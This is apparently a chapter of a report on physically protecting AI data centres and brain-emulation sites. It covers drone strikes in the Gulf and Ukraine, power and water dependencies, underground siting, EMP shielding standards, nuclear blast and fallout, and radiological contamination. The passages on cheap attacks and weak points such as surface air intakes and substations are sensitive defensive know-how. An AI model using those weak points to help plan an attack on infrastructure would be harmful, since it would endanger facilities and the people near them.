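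Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. That claim doesn't show what the computers were doing, but Iran could act on it whether or not it was true, so an owner can't rely on a site's civilian work to protect it. Such a claim would be easier to believe about a site with public links to a government.

Copies in other countries saved most of Amazon's customers. MiroHost, a Ukrainian hosting company, did even better when a Russian strike destroyed its Kyiv data centre in September. Stokel-Walker reports that the company had reserved computers in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia, and that only about one customer in 20 was affected. The keepers of a secret model or an emulation would find this harder because they would have to guard every foreign copy against theft.

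### What followed in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine

The Emirates had planned a 5-gigawatt AI campus covering 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi. In April Iran released a video threatening the campus's first phase, Stargate UAE, and showing a map of its supposed location. The Emirates is now likely to spread most of the project across the country, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Officials are also considering interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is progressing as planned.

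If the machines are spread across several sites, one strike destroys less of the project. But each site needs its own guards and air defence, and training one model across all the sites would be harder.

Russia and Ukraine have since attacked each other's data centres too. In late September 2026 Russia damaged at least six in Ukraine, claiming that the centres supported the Ukrainian armed forces. Within a week in October, Ukrainian drones hit three of the six data centres belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex. Two shut down completely, according to *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026). Ukraine's president called the attacks retaliation.

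Two of the Yandex sites reportedly house supercomputers used for AI. Yandex hasn't disclosed whether the drones damaged these machines, which run on American processors that Russia can't easily replace, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) reports that by 23 October drones had also hit centres belonging to Sber and the social network VKontakte, and that experts expected repairs to take months or years.

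Yandex also changed its terms of service so that it isn't liable when drone strikes interrupt its services. A government that rents computers from a private company should check its contract for a similar clause, because the company may have much less reason than the government to pay for air defence.

Russia's digital ministry has since recommended that existing data centres use nets, camouflage and jamming equipment, which may raise the price of their services by about 10%, according to Cybernews' *Russia desperate to camouflage its data centers*. The ministry suggests building new sites underground or in bunkers if their loss would disrupt the state's work for an hour or more, according to The Insider's *Минцифры подготовило рекомендации для дата-центров по защите от беспилотников*.

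### What Gladstone AI found

Harris and Harris, of the American consultancy Gladstone AI, had warned about cheap attacks on data centres before any of these strikes. In November 2024 they and a group of former special forces operators and intelligence professionals toured a data centre that contained AI clusters. One of the special forces veterans estimated that a strike costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The centre's head of security said that repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year.

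Harris and Harris describe this as a $2 billion facility put out of action on a budget of $20,000 to $30,000. Because the facility would still exist, it is fairer to compare the cost of the attack with the value of the time lost. If the equipment stays useful for five years, six months of use is worth about $200 million, which is still roughly 7,000 to 10,000 times the cost of the attack.

Harris and Harris also found that security was very uneven within the same site. Visitors had trouble photographing the server halls, for example, but other things that should have been difficult were easy. They blame this partly on the lack of a common standard, since operators mostly build whatever security their customers' contracts require. Many important components were on back-order for several years, so any repair would take longer.

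Some remedies are cheap. According to one operator, simple additions to the site would block the cheapest versions of the strike. Harris and Harris recommend asking people who have carried out such operations to test a new site's design before construction starts.

Outsiders can't check much of this because the published report blacks out the methods and components involved and doesn't name the interviewees. The redactions are sensible, but they prevent readers from judging whether the attack would work. Alarming findings also strengthen Harris and Harris's case for a national project, although the two argue that many of the weaknesses need fixing even without one.

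The Gulf outage gives some independent support to the repair estimate. Amazon had money and experienced engineers but still hadn't restored most services after six months. The comparison isn't exact, because Amazon was repairing ordinary cloud facilities in a region at war.

### Power and water

An attacker can also shut down a site without touching its buildings. Early on 16 April 2013, someone cut telephone cables near the Metcalf electricity substation in California, then fired rifles at it from outside the fence for about 19 minutes. The bullets damaged 17 transformers, and their cooling oil leaked out. Police arrived just after the shooting ended. Repairs took 27 days and cost more than $15 million, and nobody has been charged.

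The fence did not delay the attackers, because they never needed to cross it. An opaque wall would have helped more than a stronger fence, since it would have hidden the transformers. The grid company avoided a major blackout by sending power through other lines. A similar attack might still cut power to a gigawatt data centre, because few places have a spare gigawatt nearby.

On-site power plants remove the dependence on one substation, but most need a steady supply of fuel. Diesel generators couldn't run a gigawatt site for long, because at a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour they would burn 6 million litres a day, or about 200 tanker loads. It makes more sense to save the training run's progress, stop the run and keep power for storage, alarms and any emulation.

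Water is a similar problem. Large data centres can draw up to 5 million gallons (19 million litres) a day, and most of the water systems serving them are municipal utilities or rural cooperatives, according to the American Security Project. Any guards at these systems don't work for the data centre. Planners have to trace each supply back to its source and decide who protects it, or store enough on site to last until the supply is repaired.

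### Could the site go underground?

Rock stops most bombs. Iran built its Fordow uranium-enrichment plant inside a mountain, an estimated 80 to 90 metres down, to protect it from air attack. In June 2025 American aircraft dropped twelve 13.6-tonne bombs on it, all designed to destroy deeply buried targets. American officers said the crews had aimed at two ventilation shafts.

The damage is disputed. Donald Trump said the strikes on Fordow and two other sites had obliterated them. A leaked early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency said that Fordow's centrifuges were no longer working, but that Iran could probably start enriching uranium again within months. In the months after the attack, Iran kept the agency's inspectors out of Fordow.

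These estimates partly measure different things. A strike can wreck one plant without delaying a whole programme for long, especially if the owner has spare equipment elsewhere. Inspectors lost track of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, some of which Iran may have moved before the attack. Model weights are much easier to move than uranium, so an attacker who collapsed the hall might never know whether another copy survived.

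Fordow could be built inside a mountain partly because centrifuges use fairly little power. A gigawatt AI site turns almost all its electricity into heat, which has to reach the surface. The table compares such a site with the simple version of the human emulation described earlier, which would fit on 7,000 processors. At an assumed 2 kilowatts per processor, including supporting equipment, the emulation would use 14 megawatts. The table's figures are based on cooling air warming by 15°C and stored water by 30°C.

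| | Gigawatt AI site | 14-megawatt emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling air per second | 55,000 cubic metres | 770 cubic metres |
| Air intakes, at 10 metres a second | 5,500 square metres | 77 square metres |
| Time that 11 Olympic pools of stored water would last | 1 hour | 3 days |

The gigawatt site would need air intakes covering most of a football pitch, and exhausts of about the same size. Water could carry the heat through much smaller pipes, but the site would then need cooling towers or a river to release it. An attacker could therefore shut down the computers by destroying equipment on the surface, even if no bomb could reach the hall. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that underground construction and air defence are costly, and may not reliably protect a site from sustained attacks by swarms of cheap drones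 or from the loss of its power supply.

The emulation is a much better candidate for burial. Its air intakes could be split into several small, protected shafts, and three days of stored water would give engineers time to clear a blocked one. The advantage would shrink quickly if a faithful emulation needed more biological detail, and with it more processors. (A nuclear weapon could also threaten depths that these bombs can't reach.)

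A site can store copies of the weights deep underground, because they take up almost no space and need no cooling in storage. It can keep spare pumps and transformers in shallower shelters. Most of a gigawatt's worth of processors would probably have to stay above ground, protected by screens, nets and interceptors. If drones got through, the owner would still have the model but might have nowhere to run it for months, which would be enough for a rival that only wanted to cause delay.

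## What would an electromagnetic pulse do to the site?

An electromagnetic pulse (EMP) is a burst of electromagnetic energy that can disrupt or damage electronics and power lines. It passes through fences and most ordinary walls. According to Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, there is no evidence that an EMP physically harms people, so the guards would probably be unhurt. But it could instantly stop a brain emulation, because the emulation runs on electronics.

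### Nuclear pulses and radio devices

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the atmosphere sends a pulse to everything in its line of sight, which may be a region or most of a continent. A non-nuclear device sends out strong radio waves, and affects only what is near it. The federal infrastructure agency CISA covers both in CISA's *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Protection and Resilience Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure and Equipment* (2019), which warn that a radio device could badly damage a single data centre or substation. (A nuclear weapon that explodes near the ground also produces a pulse, which can damage equipment beyond the reach of its blast.)

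A state that wanted to stop one AI project would have little reason to choose a high-altitude nuclear explosion, because it would also disable telephones and hospitals across the region and might start a nuclear war. The site is more likely to be hit by a pulse during a wider war. But a representative of the EMP Commission, which Congress created to study the threat, said that many foreign analysts class a nuclear EMP attack as electronic or information warfare. A government that shares this view may be less reluctant to launch one.

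A non-nuclear device suits an attacker who wants to damage one building, and distance is a good defence against it. In open air, the field from a small source roughly halves each time the distance doubles. If a vehicle barrier keeps the attacker 200 metres from the hall instead of 20, the field at the wall is a tenth as strong. Guards also have to search deliveries, because someone could bring a device inside. A computer crash caused by an attack looks much like one caused by a fault, so the site would need instruments that record unusual radio fields.

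### The three phases of a nuclear pulse

Engineers divide the high-altitude pulse into three phases, called E1, E2 and E3.

The explosion's gamma rays knock electrons out of molecules in the upper atmosphere. The Earth's magnetic field deflects these electrons, which makes them radiate energy toward the ground in a pulse called E1. It lasts less than a millionth of a second and reaches about 50,000 volts a metre where it is strongest on the ground, according to Horton (2019), in *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview*. E1 mainly harms electronics. Cables act as antennas and carry its energy to the circuits at their ends, so a server on a long copper cable is at greater risk than a phone in someone's pocket. Murch (2026), in *EMP HEMP Mitigation*, notes that the pulse rises nearly 100 times faster than lightning, so some lightning protectors may react too late.

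E2 follows and lasts up to about a second. It comes from gamma rays that have scattered in the air and others that the explosion's neutrons produce. At about 100 volts a metre, it resembles a nearby lightning strike, and Horton expects it to do no harm to the transmission system. The main danger is that E1 may have just destroyed the protectors that would normally deal with E2, leaving already stressed lines and equipment exposed.

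E3 begins when the fireball's electrically charged gas pushes the Earth's magnetic field aside for about ten seconds. Heated, charged air then rises through the field for up to several minutes. The changing magnetic field drives slowly varying currents through long conductors on the ground. The EMP Commission used Soviet measurements from 1962 to estimate that the E3 electric field could reach 85 volts per kilometre in the southern United States.

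A field of 85 volts per kilometre is 0.085 volts per metre, about 590,000 times weaker than the peak of E1. But the voltage adds up along a wire. If the field points along a 200-kilometre power line, the total is 85 × 200, or 17,000 volts. Across a campus 1 kilometre wide, it is only 85 volts.

Large power lines operate at far more than 17,000 volts, but their equipment depends on the current reversing direction many times a second. E3 adds a current that hardly changes from one second to the next, which magnetises a transformer's iron core in one direction until it cannot be magnetised any further. The transformer then overheats and draws extra current, which can pull down the voltage of the whole grid. The main effect of E3 on the site would therefore be a power failure.

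Solar storms drive similar currents. In March 1989, one collapsed Quebec's power grid in 92 seconds, and more than six million people lost electricity for nine hours. Engineers can use such storms to check their models of E3, but not of E1, because the sun produces nothing like E1. According to CISA, a solar storm comes with 18 to 72 hours of warning, and a nuclear pulse with a few minutes at most. The site's staff would have time to save their work and disconnect the site from the grid before a solar storm, but perhaps not before an attack.

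### What happened in 1962

On the night of 8 July 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. Some streetlights went out in Honolulu, about 1,450 kilometres away, and so did communications from the island of Kauai (Boatman 2022, *Sixty Years After, Physicists Model Electromagnetic Pulse of a Once-Secret Nuclear Test*).

The Hawaiian streetlight failures are the most famous evidence of EMP damage, and writers have used them to support both alarm and reassurance. In *Did High-Altitude EMP Cause the Hawaiian Streetlight Incident?* (Vittitoe, 1989), a Sandia National Laboratories engineer analyzed one of the failed circuits. About 30 strings of lights failed, or roughly 1% of the island's streetlights, whereas a severe storm typically caused about four such failures. The pulse damaged no lamps. In each string, a fuse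 smaller than a quarter failed, and workmen could repair many of these fuses by filing the metal discs inside and putting them back.

Vittitoe calculated that the pulse put about 950 volts across a fuse that failed at 1,000 to 1,200 volts. The pulse could therefore have broken some fuses, particularly where the circuit's own voltage added to it, and left others intact. The circuit he studied also pointed almost directly at the explosion, so voltage built up along the wires as the pulse swept past. His analysis explains why only a few strings failed, though he admits that it isn't rigorous, because important details of the 1962 wiring are lost.

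The pulse did little of the damage directly. Vittitoe estimates that it delivered 56 millionths of a joule to the fuse, enough to melt less than a millionth of a gram of lead. The pulse started a spark, and the circuit's ordinary current then flowed through the gap and did most of the melting.

Emanuelson's *Soviet Test 184* describes a similar problem with Soviet military diesel generators, some of which failed a while after high-altitude nuclear tests over Kazakhstan later in 1962. The Soviet scientist Vladimir Loborev explained that the pulse pierced the insulation at a weak point, and the generator's own voltage then burned it out. An AI site would rely on its backup generators after a pulse, so engineers should inspect them even if they start normally. Equipment that is switched off and unplugged has a better chance of surviving, because it has no operating voltage to burn out the damaged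 insulation.

The Soviet test with the largest effects was a 300-kiloton explosion 290 kilometres up. *Response of long lines to nuclear high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP)* (Greetsai, Kozlovsky and colleagues, 1998) reports that an overhead communications line about 500 kilometres long failed when the pulse damaged its protective devices. The pulse also disabled a power cable buried 90 centimetres underground, because the pulse's E3 component penetrates soil. Emanuelson thinks the cable's reported length of 1,000 kilometres is implausible.

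Several sources mention a fire at the power plant in the city of Karaganda. Some writers say the plant was completely destroyed, but that claim should carry little weight in a threat model, because Emanuelson could trace it only to one sentence in the notes of a 1995 meeting between Russian and American scientists.

The Space Review's *The EMP threat* points out that Hawaii's power lines were much shorter than those on the American mainland, so the light damage there doesn't show that a continental grid would survive. Electronics have also become more delicate. In tests, it took a pulse of about 1 joule to damage a vacuum tube, but only a ten-millionth of a joule to damage one kind of semiconductor diode. The 1962 events are good evidence that long lines and their protectors can fail, but weak evidence of how a modern server would fare.

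### Walls, cables and pipes

A closed metal box keeps most of a pulse out, because the field drives currents around the metal instead of reaching the inside. Engineers measure how well it works in decibels:

decibels = 20 × log₁₀(field outside ÷ field inside)

Every 20 decibels of shielding therefore cuts the field by a factor of 10, so 80 decibels cuts it by a factor of 10,000. If E1 is 50,000 volts a metre outside the box, it is 5 volts a metre inside. The table gives the result for other amounts of shielding.

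| Shielding | Field cut by | Field left from 50,000 volts a metre | Who uses this figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 decibels | 3.2 times | 15,800 | CISA, for the buildings in its damage maps |
| 30 decibels | 32 times | 1,600 | CISA, as the minimum for its third protection level |
| 40 decibels | 100 times | 500 | Murch, as a benchmark for telecom buildings |
| 80 decibels | 10,000 times | 5 | CISA, as the minimum for its highest level |

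CISA modelled the damage to equipment on Ethernet cables 100 feet (30 metres) long. In the model, 20 decibels of protection kept the damage local, and 30 decibels prevented it entirely. These results are simulated, and an AI cluster has different cables, but they suggest that moderate shielding would prevent most of the damage.

The calculation assumes that the box has no openings. A copper cable through the wall would carry the pulse inside however thick the metal was. Each cable therefore needs a surge arrester, which diverts the large current into the ground, followed by a filter, which blocks the fast part of the pulse that gets past the arrester. Metal-free optical fibre needs neither because it doesn't conduct electricity. A motor outside the shield can also supply power without a cable by turning a generator inside through a non-conducting shaft.

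Air has to enter through metal tubes too narrow for radio waves to travel down, which means much narrower than half a wavelength. CISA calls for protection up to 10 gigahertz, where the wavelength is 3 centimetres. At that frequency, a wave in a square tube 5 millimetres across fades by about 26 decibels for every 5 millimetres of depth, so a metal honeycomb 2 centimetres deep weakens it by roughly 100 decibels. People enter through two doors in a row, at least one of which is always shut.

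The technique is routine for a small room but awkward for a gigawatt of computers. An air-cooled site of that size would need honeycomb over all its enormous intakes and exhausts, and somebody would have to keep the honeycomb free of dust and corrosion. A site for an emulation would have much smaller intakes, which would be easier to protect.

### Standards and costs

The US Department of Defense's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based C4I Facilities* (1998), usually known as MIL-STD-188-125-1, applies to permanent sites with urgent command and communications duties. The standard sets minimum requirements for protecting these sites from damage and from temporary upsets that would interrupt the mission. The builders must test the finished site to show that it meets these requirements. In one kind of test, engineers inject a pulse into each cable outside the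 barrier and measure how much gets through.

A separate Department of Defense standard, MIL-STD-2169, describes the pulse that a site must withstand. The military doesn't release its worst-case figures for commercial use, so a private owner can't easily check a design against them, though a government owner could. For civilian infrastructure, the Department of Energy's *CESER Waveform Application Guide* (2023) explains how to test equipment and run models with the pulses that the department recommended in 2021.

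CISA's guidelines have four levels, and an owner chooses one by deciding how long an outage is acceptable.

| Level | Acceptable outage | Main protection | Backup power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Days | Unplugged spares; surge protectors rated at least for lightning | One week of fuel |
| 2 | Hours | Surge protectors rated for EMP; fibre or shielded cables | Protected from surges that arrive through the grid |
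| 3 | Minutes | Shielded racks, rooms or buildings, with at least 30 decibels | 30 days, protected from EMP |
| 4 | Seconds | Military standards, with at least 80 decibels | At least 30 days to military standards, plus another source |

Level 3 seems a sensible minimum for the halls, because Level 2 doesn't require shielding around the processors, and replacing damaged ones could take months. Level 2 might otherwise be enough for a training run, which can tolerate a pause of several hours if its progress is saved. A running emulation probably needs Level 4, since even a few seconds without power could make it lose recent memories.

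CISA says that Level 3 protection costs far less than 1% of the system's cost at many sites, and that Level 4 should cost 1% to 5% if designers include it from the start. Best EMP Solutions, a vendor, reproduces two other estimates, both for protection against E1 and radio devices. One is 3–4% for a new facility and 10–20% for an existing one, and the other is 5–10% for a new facility and more than 30% for an existing one. The lower pair comes from William Radasky, who is also a principal author of CISA's guidelines, so even one expert's figures vary with what they include.

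On a $100 billion campus, protection would cost $1 billion to $5 billion (1% to 5%) if included during construction, and $10 billion to more than $30 billion if added later. These estimates are very rough, because most of the money at such a campus goes on servers and chips, and the percentages probably come from much smaller buildings. The owner still has a strong reason to decide before construction starts.

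The owner may not need military-standard protection everywhere, because most of an AI site, like a telephone exchange, can restart after a brief disruption. Murch considers military standards unnecessary for commercial telecoms. He advises engineers to measure the shielding a building already has and work out what each system needs to avoid damage.

### Shielding against leaks is a different job

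Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft already requires shielded rooms and filtered power to stop computers from leaking information by radio. CISA says that many defences against EMP also help against eavesdropping, but shielding and filters designed to stop eavesdropping won't necessarily protect the computers from a pulse.

A metal wall weakens a field by the same proportion in either direction. Blocking a pulse differs from blocking leaked signals mostly at the cables. Leaked signals are extremely faint, so the filters that block them need to handle only the normal supply current and a trace of radio noise. A pulse can drive a large surge into the same filter, which may break down its insulation or saturate its coils so that they stop filtering. A filter that passes every test for leaks could therefore still fail the first time a pulse arrives.

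The two defences also cover different equipment. Designers guarding only against leaked signals might shield only the machines that handle secrets. Cooling pumps and generator controls hold few secrets, but if a pulse disables them, even shielded processors soon have to shut down. Planners can save money by building one enclosure for both purposes, provided they specify filters and surge arresters for the pulse and test them at full strength.

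### Would the grid collapse?

The most serious warnings come from the EMP Commission, whose *Executive Report on Assessing the Threat from EMP* (2018) says that a country with only a few nuclear weapons could cause "widespread, long-lasting damage" to American infrastructure and threaten the survival of most of the population. The commission's chairman, William Graham, said that a year-long nationwide blackout could kill millions through starvation, disease and social collapse.

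The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit whose members are largely power companies, reached a much milder conclusion in April 2019. Its three-year study combined laboratory tests with attack scenarios from Los Alamos National Laboratory (EPRI, 2019). The study found that a pulse could damage electronics on the transmission system and cause a regional voltage collapse. But it found no support for a nationwide blackout lasting many months or years, as Power Magazine reports.

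Much of the disagreement is about large transformers. Few factories make them, and each one is built to order. If hundreds burned out, parts of the country might wait years for power. Emanuelson cites studies in which an extreme solar storm damages about 365 of them and leaves 40% of Americans without electricity for 4 to 10 years. EPRI found that possible damage to large transformers was minimal, according to Transformer Technology's *EPRI report reveals existing tech would protect U.S. grid against electromagnetic pulses* (2019). If that is right, engineers would mostly have to replace electronics and restart the grid, which would be much quicker.

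Critics have good points against both sides. The Space Review complains that the EMP Commission's public reports omit the strength of the pulse used in its equipment tests, so outsiders can't tell how vulnerable the equipment is. The prediction of mass death also depends on the blackout lasting a year, which EPRI disputes.

EPRI's members might have to pay for protection. They represent about 90% of the electricity generated and delivered in the United States, according to EPRI's *Written Testimony* to the Senate. The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force commends EPRI's work in its *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019), but warns that a government relying on EPRI's methods and conclusions would leave the grid without effective protection. The task force drew on nearly 200 people from the armed forces, government, universities and industry.

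EPRI's study was also narrow. It considered a single explosion, according to *EPRI EMP Report & Grid Security*, a summary by EEI, the power companies' trade association. The study covered only the transmission system, not power stations. Horton, who works for EPRI, says in EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* that a real pulse "would hit everything" and that the institute hasn't solved the problem.

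EPRI's result is probably the better guide to the transformers, because it rests on extensive testing and the prediction of a year-long blackout does not. It is much weaker evidence about whether power stations, gas pipelines and telephones would work well enough for engineers to restart the grid. Even by EPRI's account, a site in the affected region could lose grid power without warning, and the dispute is mainly about how long the outage would last.

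### Working processors with no power

Model weights are the easiest thing at the site to protect. A copy on an unplugged drive in a closed metal box would almost certainly survive, and CISA's cheapest level of protection suggests wrapping spare electronics in aluminium foil. A copy of the smallest human emulation would need a shielded cabinet. Nextgov's *DHS Report Offers Electromagnetic Pulse Protection Measures for Critical Infrastructure* (2022) describes repairing equipment with readily available spares as an alternative to protecting every machine. This doesn't work for the processors, because nobody keeps enough spares to replace a gigawatt of them.

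If the shielding works, the processors survive as well, and the site then needs electricity. A gigawatt site would burn 6 million litres of diesel a day, so the 30 days of fuel in CISA's Level 3 would come to 180 million litres, or about 6,000 tanker loads. The 14-megawatt emulation would burn 84,000 litres a day. A month's supply would fill one Olympic swimming pool, and burying that much fuel is quite practical.

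An on-site gas plant, like the one planned at Paducah, would still depend on a pipeline, whose pumping stations have electronic controls and may use electricity from the failed grid. Even if the operators protected everything inside their fence, they could run out of gas and have to stop training.

A rival outside the affected region could keep training during the outage. The government might want to reconnect its AI site first, but power would be scarce while engineers restarted the grid, and hospitals and water pumps would need it too.

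## Could the site survive a nuclear or radiological attack?

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the atmosphere affects the site mainly through its electromagnetic pulse. A weapon that explodes nearby also produces blast, heat, ground shock and radiation, and could destroy the building and kill everyone in it. A radiological attack spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. It would probably leave the machines working but keep people away from them.

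### What a nearby explosion does

Blast is the main danger to an ordinary data hall. The explosion drives air outward, which causes a sudden rise in pressure (overpressure) and a violent wind. Atomic Archive gives overpressures in pounds per square inch (psi) for a 1-megaton explosion, equal to a million tonnes of TNT, about 2,400 metres above the ground.

| Distance | Overpressure | Wind | Typical damage |
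|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 km | 20 psi | 760 km/h | Reinforced concrete buildings are levelled |
| 4.8 km | 10 psi | 470 km/h | Most factories and commercial buildings collapse |
| 7.0 km | 5 psi | 260 km/h | Light commercial buildings are destroyed, heavier ones badly damaged |
| 9.5 km | 3 psi | 150 km/h | Steel-framed buildings lose their walls |
| 18.6 km | 1 psi | 60 km/h | Some damage to buildings, and flying glass |

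A hall built as a large steel-framed shed could lose its walls more than 9 kilometres from the detonation. The human body can withstand up to 30 psi of blast pressure, more than enough to level concrete buildings, so most blast deaths happen when a building falls on people or the wind throws them into something.

The fireball also gives off enough heat to start fires, and the blast starts more by breaking gas lines. Any fuel tanks and large batteries at the site would feed these fires. The danger underground is ground shock, which resembles a short, violent earthquake and can snap pipes and topple racks even if the tunnel doesn't collapse.

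The explosion also releases gamma rays and neutrons in the first minute. With a megaton weapon, the air absorbs most of this prompt radiation within roughly 3 kilometres, where the blast would already have flattened an ordinary hall. The radiation matters more for strong buildings and smaller weapons. It can upset many circuits at once and may trigger latch-up, a fault in which radiation opens a path for a destructive current through a chip. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) describes this fault in satellites.

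Fallout is radioactive dust that forms when the fireball touches the ground and draws up soil. The dust drifts downwind and settles over the following hours. HSToday's *FEMA Releases Updated Planning Guidance for Response to a Nuclear Detonation* notes that an explosion at low altitude can do more blast and heat damage but may leave much less fallout nearby. A buried site is more likely to get heavy fallout at its entrance, because an attacker has to explode the weapon at or below the surface to shake the rock.

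### How far apart must two sites be?

The owner could keep a second site far enough away that one explosion couldn't destroy both. The energy of a blast spreads through a volume of air, and volume grows with the cube of distance, so the reach of a given overpressure grows with the cube root of the weapon's energy, or yield:

new distance = old distance × ∛(new yield ÷ old yield)

Ten times the yield reaches 2.15 times as far, and a thousand times the yield reaches only ten times as far. (The rule assumes that the height of the explosion grows in the same proportion.)

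The worst place for a single explosion is halfway between the sites, so they must be twice as far apart as the distance at which each could withstand the blast. The table applies this rule to Atomic Archive's figures.

| Yield | Separation if each site can withstand 3 psi | If each can withstand only 1 psi |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kilotons | 4 km | 8 km |
| 100 kilotons | 9 km | 17 km |
| 1 megaton | 19 km | 37 km |
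| 10 megatons | 41 km | 80 km |

These distances are short enough that some of Amazon's availability zones, which are up to 100 kilometres apart, could pass this test even for 10 megatons. But the test covers only blast. Heat from a large weapon reaches further than the cube-root rule predicts, fallout can travel hundreds of kilometres downwind, and two sites on the same power grid could lose power at the same time. A sensible second site would be several hundred kilometres away, on another grid, and not downwind of the first.

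A nuclear-armed state can strike both sites if it has two weapons, so separating them helps most when the attacker doesn't know where the second one is. It is hard to hide computers that draw a gigawatt, but fairly easy to hide a cabinet of drives.

### What does deep burial buy?

Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado is the best-known bunker for work that must continue through a nuclear war. American engineers built it in the 1960s for NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a $142 million complex that covers 5.1 acres (2 hectares) under 1,800 feet (550 metres) of rock. Its 15 buildings stand on 1,319 steel springs, which soften the jolt from the rock. Colorado Springs Pioneers Museum's *NORAD* gives 937 springs, and says the builders had to reinforce weak rock at one tunnel junction with concrete 4 to 14 feet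 thick. The blast doors weigh about 25 tons each. U.S. Space Force's *Beyond the Blast Doors* adds that the complex has valves to keep blast out of its air supply and filters to clean the air.

None of this has faced a real attack. When a reporter asked whether more powerful modern warheads could defeat the complex, its deputy director replied, "I don't think we would be open if it was", according to iNFOnews. An official could say little more than that, and planners can't use the answer to decide how deep to build.

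*Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (National Research Council, 2005) found that many important buried facilities are beyond the reach of conventional bombs. Burial can therefore force an attacker to choose between using a nuclear weapon and leaving the facility alone, which is probably its greatest benefit.

Burying a facility doesn't put it out of reach of nuclear weapons. An explosion a few metres underground passes much more of its energy into the rock than one on the surface, so it needs only a fifteenth to a twenty-fifth of the yield to do the same damage. The committee calculated that weapons detonated at that depth could threaten facilities down to about 200 metres at 300 kilotons and about 300 metres at 1 megaton.

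Those two depths fit the cube-root rule. One megaton is 3.3 times 300 kilotons, the cube root of 3.3 is about 1.5, and 300 metres is 1.5 times 200. If the rule continues to hold, an attacker needs about eight times the yield for each doubling of depth. Digging deeper is therefore worthwhile, but the result is imprecise because the American data came from only eight underground nuclear tests on tunnels, just two of which were dedicated to structures in solid granite.

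As with conventional bombs, an explosion that failed to crack the chamber could still bury its entrances and air shafts.

Burying the site makes an attack more dangerous for people nearby, because weapons can't penetrate deep enough to contain their own fallout. The committee estimated that an attack on a target in or near a city would cause thousands to more than a million casualties, depending mainly on the weapon's yield. In a remote area, a small weapon could cause hundreds of casualties, and a large one could cause hundreds of thousands if the wind direction were unfavourable. The government should therefore build the site far from cities. However, an attacker who expects few deaths may be less reluctant to strike.

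### Staying in operation afterwards

A chamber that survives must then run without the grid, ordinary cooling or relief staff, and fallout determines for how long. As a rule of thumb, fallout radiation weakens tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion. If the dose rate outside the door is 10 sieverts an hour one hour after the explosion, about half an hour's exposure would be enough to kill most people. The rate would fall to about 1 sievert an hour after 7 hours, 0.1 after two days and 0.01 after two weeks. A relief worker who then spent half an hour outdoors would receive 0.005 sieverts, a quarter of a common yearly limit for radiation workers.

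The site should therefore be able to run on its own for at least two weeks. Diesel for the 14-megawatt emulation described earlier is easy enough to store, but two weeks of cooling water would fill 54 Olympic pools. Slowing or pausing the emulation would reduce the water needed. A pause would do no damage if the operators saved the emulation's state exactly, though they should ask it beforehand whether it agrees to be paused. The generators also need a large flow of air, which the site would have to filter while fallout is coming down.

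The site would also be short of staff. On an ordinary day, only about a quarter of the shift workers would be inside when the doors closed. A room under the two-person rule might have just two of its nine employees, who would soon have to sleep. Others could move in during a crisis, but they might refuse to leave their families outside. Draft guidance by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory recommends the centre of a building or its basement as the best protection from fallout, and recommends that people without good shelter reach some within 15 minutes. A site might keep more of its staff by offering their families that shelter.

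NORAD's history suggests how hard it is to operate from a bunker permanently. It moved its main command centre from Cheyenne Mountain to a nearby air force base in 2008, according to the Space Force. *The Secret World of NORAD* (Behar, 2018) dates the move to 2006 and explains that the agency had outgrown its space in the mountain. Cheyenne Mountain is now an alternate centre, and NORAD's staff would move back if an attack seemed imminent. An AI project would outgrow a bunker much faster, since each new model tends to need more processors. A gigawatt's worth of processors can't be moved in at short notice, though copies of the weights can be stored there in advance.

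### Radiological attack

Far more groups could attempt a radiological attack than a nuclear one, because it needs no nuclear weapon. In 1995 Chechen separatists left a package containing radioactive caesium in a Moscow park and told a television crew where to find it. They didn't disperse the caesium, and nobody was hurt, but the incident frightened people. No group has yet carried out a deadly attack by dispersing radioactive material with a conventional explosive, so the best evidence on contamination comes from accidents.

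In September 1987, two people in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took a caesium source from an abandoned radiotherapy clinic, hoping to sell it as scrap. Someone broke it open, and friends and relatives took home pieces of the powder, which glowed blue. Four people died. *Radiation sources*, a summary by the International Atomic Energy Agency, reports that a physicist first measured the radiation 16 days after the theft.

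Officials in Goiânia screened more than 112,000 people and found 249 contaminated, or about one in 450. They found significant contamination in 85 houses, moved 200 people out of 41 of them, and demolished seven. More than 700 workers took part in the clean-up, which lasted until March 1988 and produced 3,500 cubic metres of waste, enough to fill over 275 lorries. IRPA's *Goiania's Legacy* puts the volume at 3,000 cubic metres and states that the waste has to stay isolated for 300 years. Caesium-137 loses half its radioactivity every 30 years, so about a thousandth will remain after 300 years, and waiting two weeks for it to fade, as with fallout, would not help.

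The IAEA blames the large volume of waste directly on the limits officials set. It says that strong public pressure led them to set these well below what a balance of costs and benefits would have given. The owner of an AI site would face the same pressure. Before any attack, the owner should agree with regulators and staff on the dose at which people may return, and on whether volunteers may accept a higher one. Otherwise the site might stay shut for months while officials argued about a small risk.

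Radiation detectors at the gates and air intakes would detect contamination much sooner than it was discovered in Goiânia. They would also expose a hoax, which without them could empty the site as quickly as a real attack.

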